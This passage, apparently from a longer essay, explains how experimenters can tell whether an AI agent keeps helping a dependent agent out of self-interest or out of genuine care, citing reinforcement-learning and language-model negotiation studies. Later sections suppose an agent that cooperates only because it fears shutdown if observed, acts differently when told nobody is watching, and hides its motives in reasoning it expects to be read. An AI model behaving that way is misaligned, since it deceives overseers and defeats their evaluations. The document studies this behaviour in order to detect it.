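Cooperation can break down for reasons unrelated to power. One is exploration, in which a learning agent tries actions that currently seem worse to learn more about them. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents shared one neural network, and a parameter called the temperature controlled how much they explored. The researchers gradually lowered the temperature over 95,000 training steps, then switched off learning and measured cooperation for another 5,000 steps. They ran each configuration with 30 random seeds.

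The main comparison of exploration levels used the same payoffs throughout. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 and mutual defection gave each 0, while an agent that exploited a cooperator received 1.25 and the cooperator received −0.25. With a partner that never forgives a defection, these payoffs make cooperation worthwhile at a discount factor of only 0.2, and the agents' discount factor was 0.99. Cooperation stayed relatively high when the average exploration temperature over the first half of training was no more than about 0.2, but fell steadily above that. Every group had the same low temperature of 0.10 during the final measurement, so the difference in cooperation came from what the agents had learned earlier.

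Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which had to learn from agents in different situations while their neighbours kept changing. As exploration increased, the network's estimates of the value of cooperating and defecting moved closer together. Cooperation held up much better when the network received both the current temperature and the stage of training as inputs. Weng and Lee also split the agents into ten groups with separate networks. This made cooperation less sensitive to high levels of exploration, but the groups cooperated much less to begin with.

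Exploration may also have weakened the incentive to cooperate during training, even though the payoffs stayed the same. If D acts at random in half of all rounds and otherwise follows its usual policy, K loses only half as much later help after a betrayal. The breakdown point then falls from 2.89 to 1.78. Either effect would mislead an experimenter who looked only at the payoffs.

The study used one learning method with shared networks, so a K with its own network might not fail in the same way. Still, the experimenter should keep exploration the same in every condition and check that the self-interested agent cooperates at w = 0. If it doesn't, K's failure to cooperate under the same settings is no evidence that power changed its behaviour. K and D may also have settled into mutual refusal.

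### When cooperation survives although it no longer pays

K may keep cooperating because it doesn't recognise its own power. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small language models negotiate the price of a house, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. In six versions of the instructions, the researchers made one or both sides stronger or weaker by changing their alternatives to a deal and their time pressure.

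The models largely ignored these differences. When GPT-4.1-mini received details about the house, its median price was $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. Without those details, it was $225,000 in all six versions. Models often made larger concessions when strong than when weak. All four were small models from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of October 2026 may respond better to leverage. But a K that overlooked its alternatives in this way could keep caring for D at w = 3.9 without valuing D's welfare.

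Habit can produce the same result, as it did for the slow learner described earlier. To check for both problems, the experimenter can replace D with a machine. The machine makes goods worth 4 to K every round and needs maintenance that lowers K's payoff by 1. If K skips maintenance once, the machine still delivers in that round but then breaks permanently. K faces the same choice as before, except that the machine has no welfare for K to care about. With δ = 0.9, any K that understands its situation should stop maintaining the machine when w passes 2.89. If K abandons the machine at that point but keeps caring for D, ignorance and habit are unlikely to explain the difference. If K keeps maintaining the machine too, the experimenter can infer little about K's motives from its care for D.

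A self-interested K may also keep caring for D to protect its reputation. To check for this, the experimenter should repeat the runs in a setting where nobody else can find out how K treats D. If K then stops caring for D, it had probably been protecting its reputation.

K may also suspect that it is being tested. Suppose w is 3.9 and K thinks the experimenter will, with probability q, shut it down before the next round if it betrays D. At δ = 0.9, K can expect 30 if it keeps cooperating and 39.1 − 35.1q if it betrays D. A purely self-interested K will therefore keep cooperating if q is at least 26%. Removing the other agents doesn't remove this reason to cooperate, and neither does raising w, since a K with a higher income has more to lose from being shut down.

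The experimenter can vary the signs of a test, for example by telling K in some runs that nobody will review its actions. If K gives less care in those runs, fear of the experimenter was probably part of its motive. If nothing changes, K may care about D, or it may not believe what it was told. K's written reasoning may help if K mentions being watched, but if K expects someone to read it, K has the same incentive to hide its motives there.

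### Inferring K's motives from where it stops

K is very probably cooperating for its own advantage if it stops cooperating near 2.89 when D resists threats and near 1.78 when D gives in half the time, and if these points stay the same whether K can reach 4 places or 64. Exploration or random errors are unlikely to produce this whole pattern. A single early breakdown in cooperation is much weaker evidence, because a K that cares about D may also fail to learn how to help.

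A later stopping point can show roughly how much K values D's payoff. If K still cares for D at w = 3.1 but stops by w = 3.6, and the experimenter has ruled out other explanations, then K values each unit of D's payoff at between 0.09 and 0.30 of a unit of its own. K has some regard for D, but not enough to keep caring for it once K no longer needs D's goods. Classifying K as either selfish or caring would leave out this estimate, which is the most useful part of the result.

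If K never stops cooperating, the agents with known motives help show how strong the evidence is that K is strongly caring. Suppose the experimenter initially considers K equally likely to be purely self-interested or strongly caring. At w = 3.9, the strongly caring agent continues cooperating in 95% of runs, while the self-interested agent continues in 10% because of errors in learning. If K continues in one run, the probability that it is strongly caring rises to about 90%. If the self-interested agent had continued in 40% of runs, that probability would be only about 70%.

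More runs would normally strengthen the conclusion, but K may make the same choice in every run if it suspects a test or doesn't know its own power. The self-interested agent used for comparison may have neither problem, especially if it is a simple program that can't recognise a test. Its 10% error rate would then underestimate K's, and K's motives could remain in doubt even after a thousand runs in which it kept caring for D.
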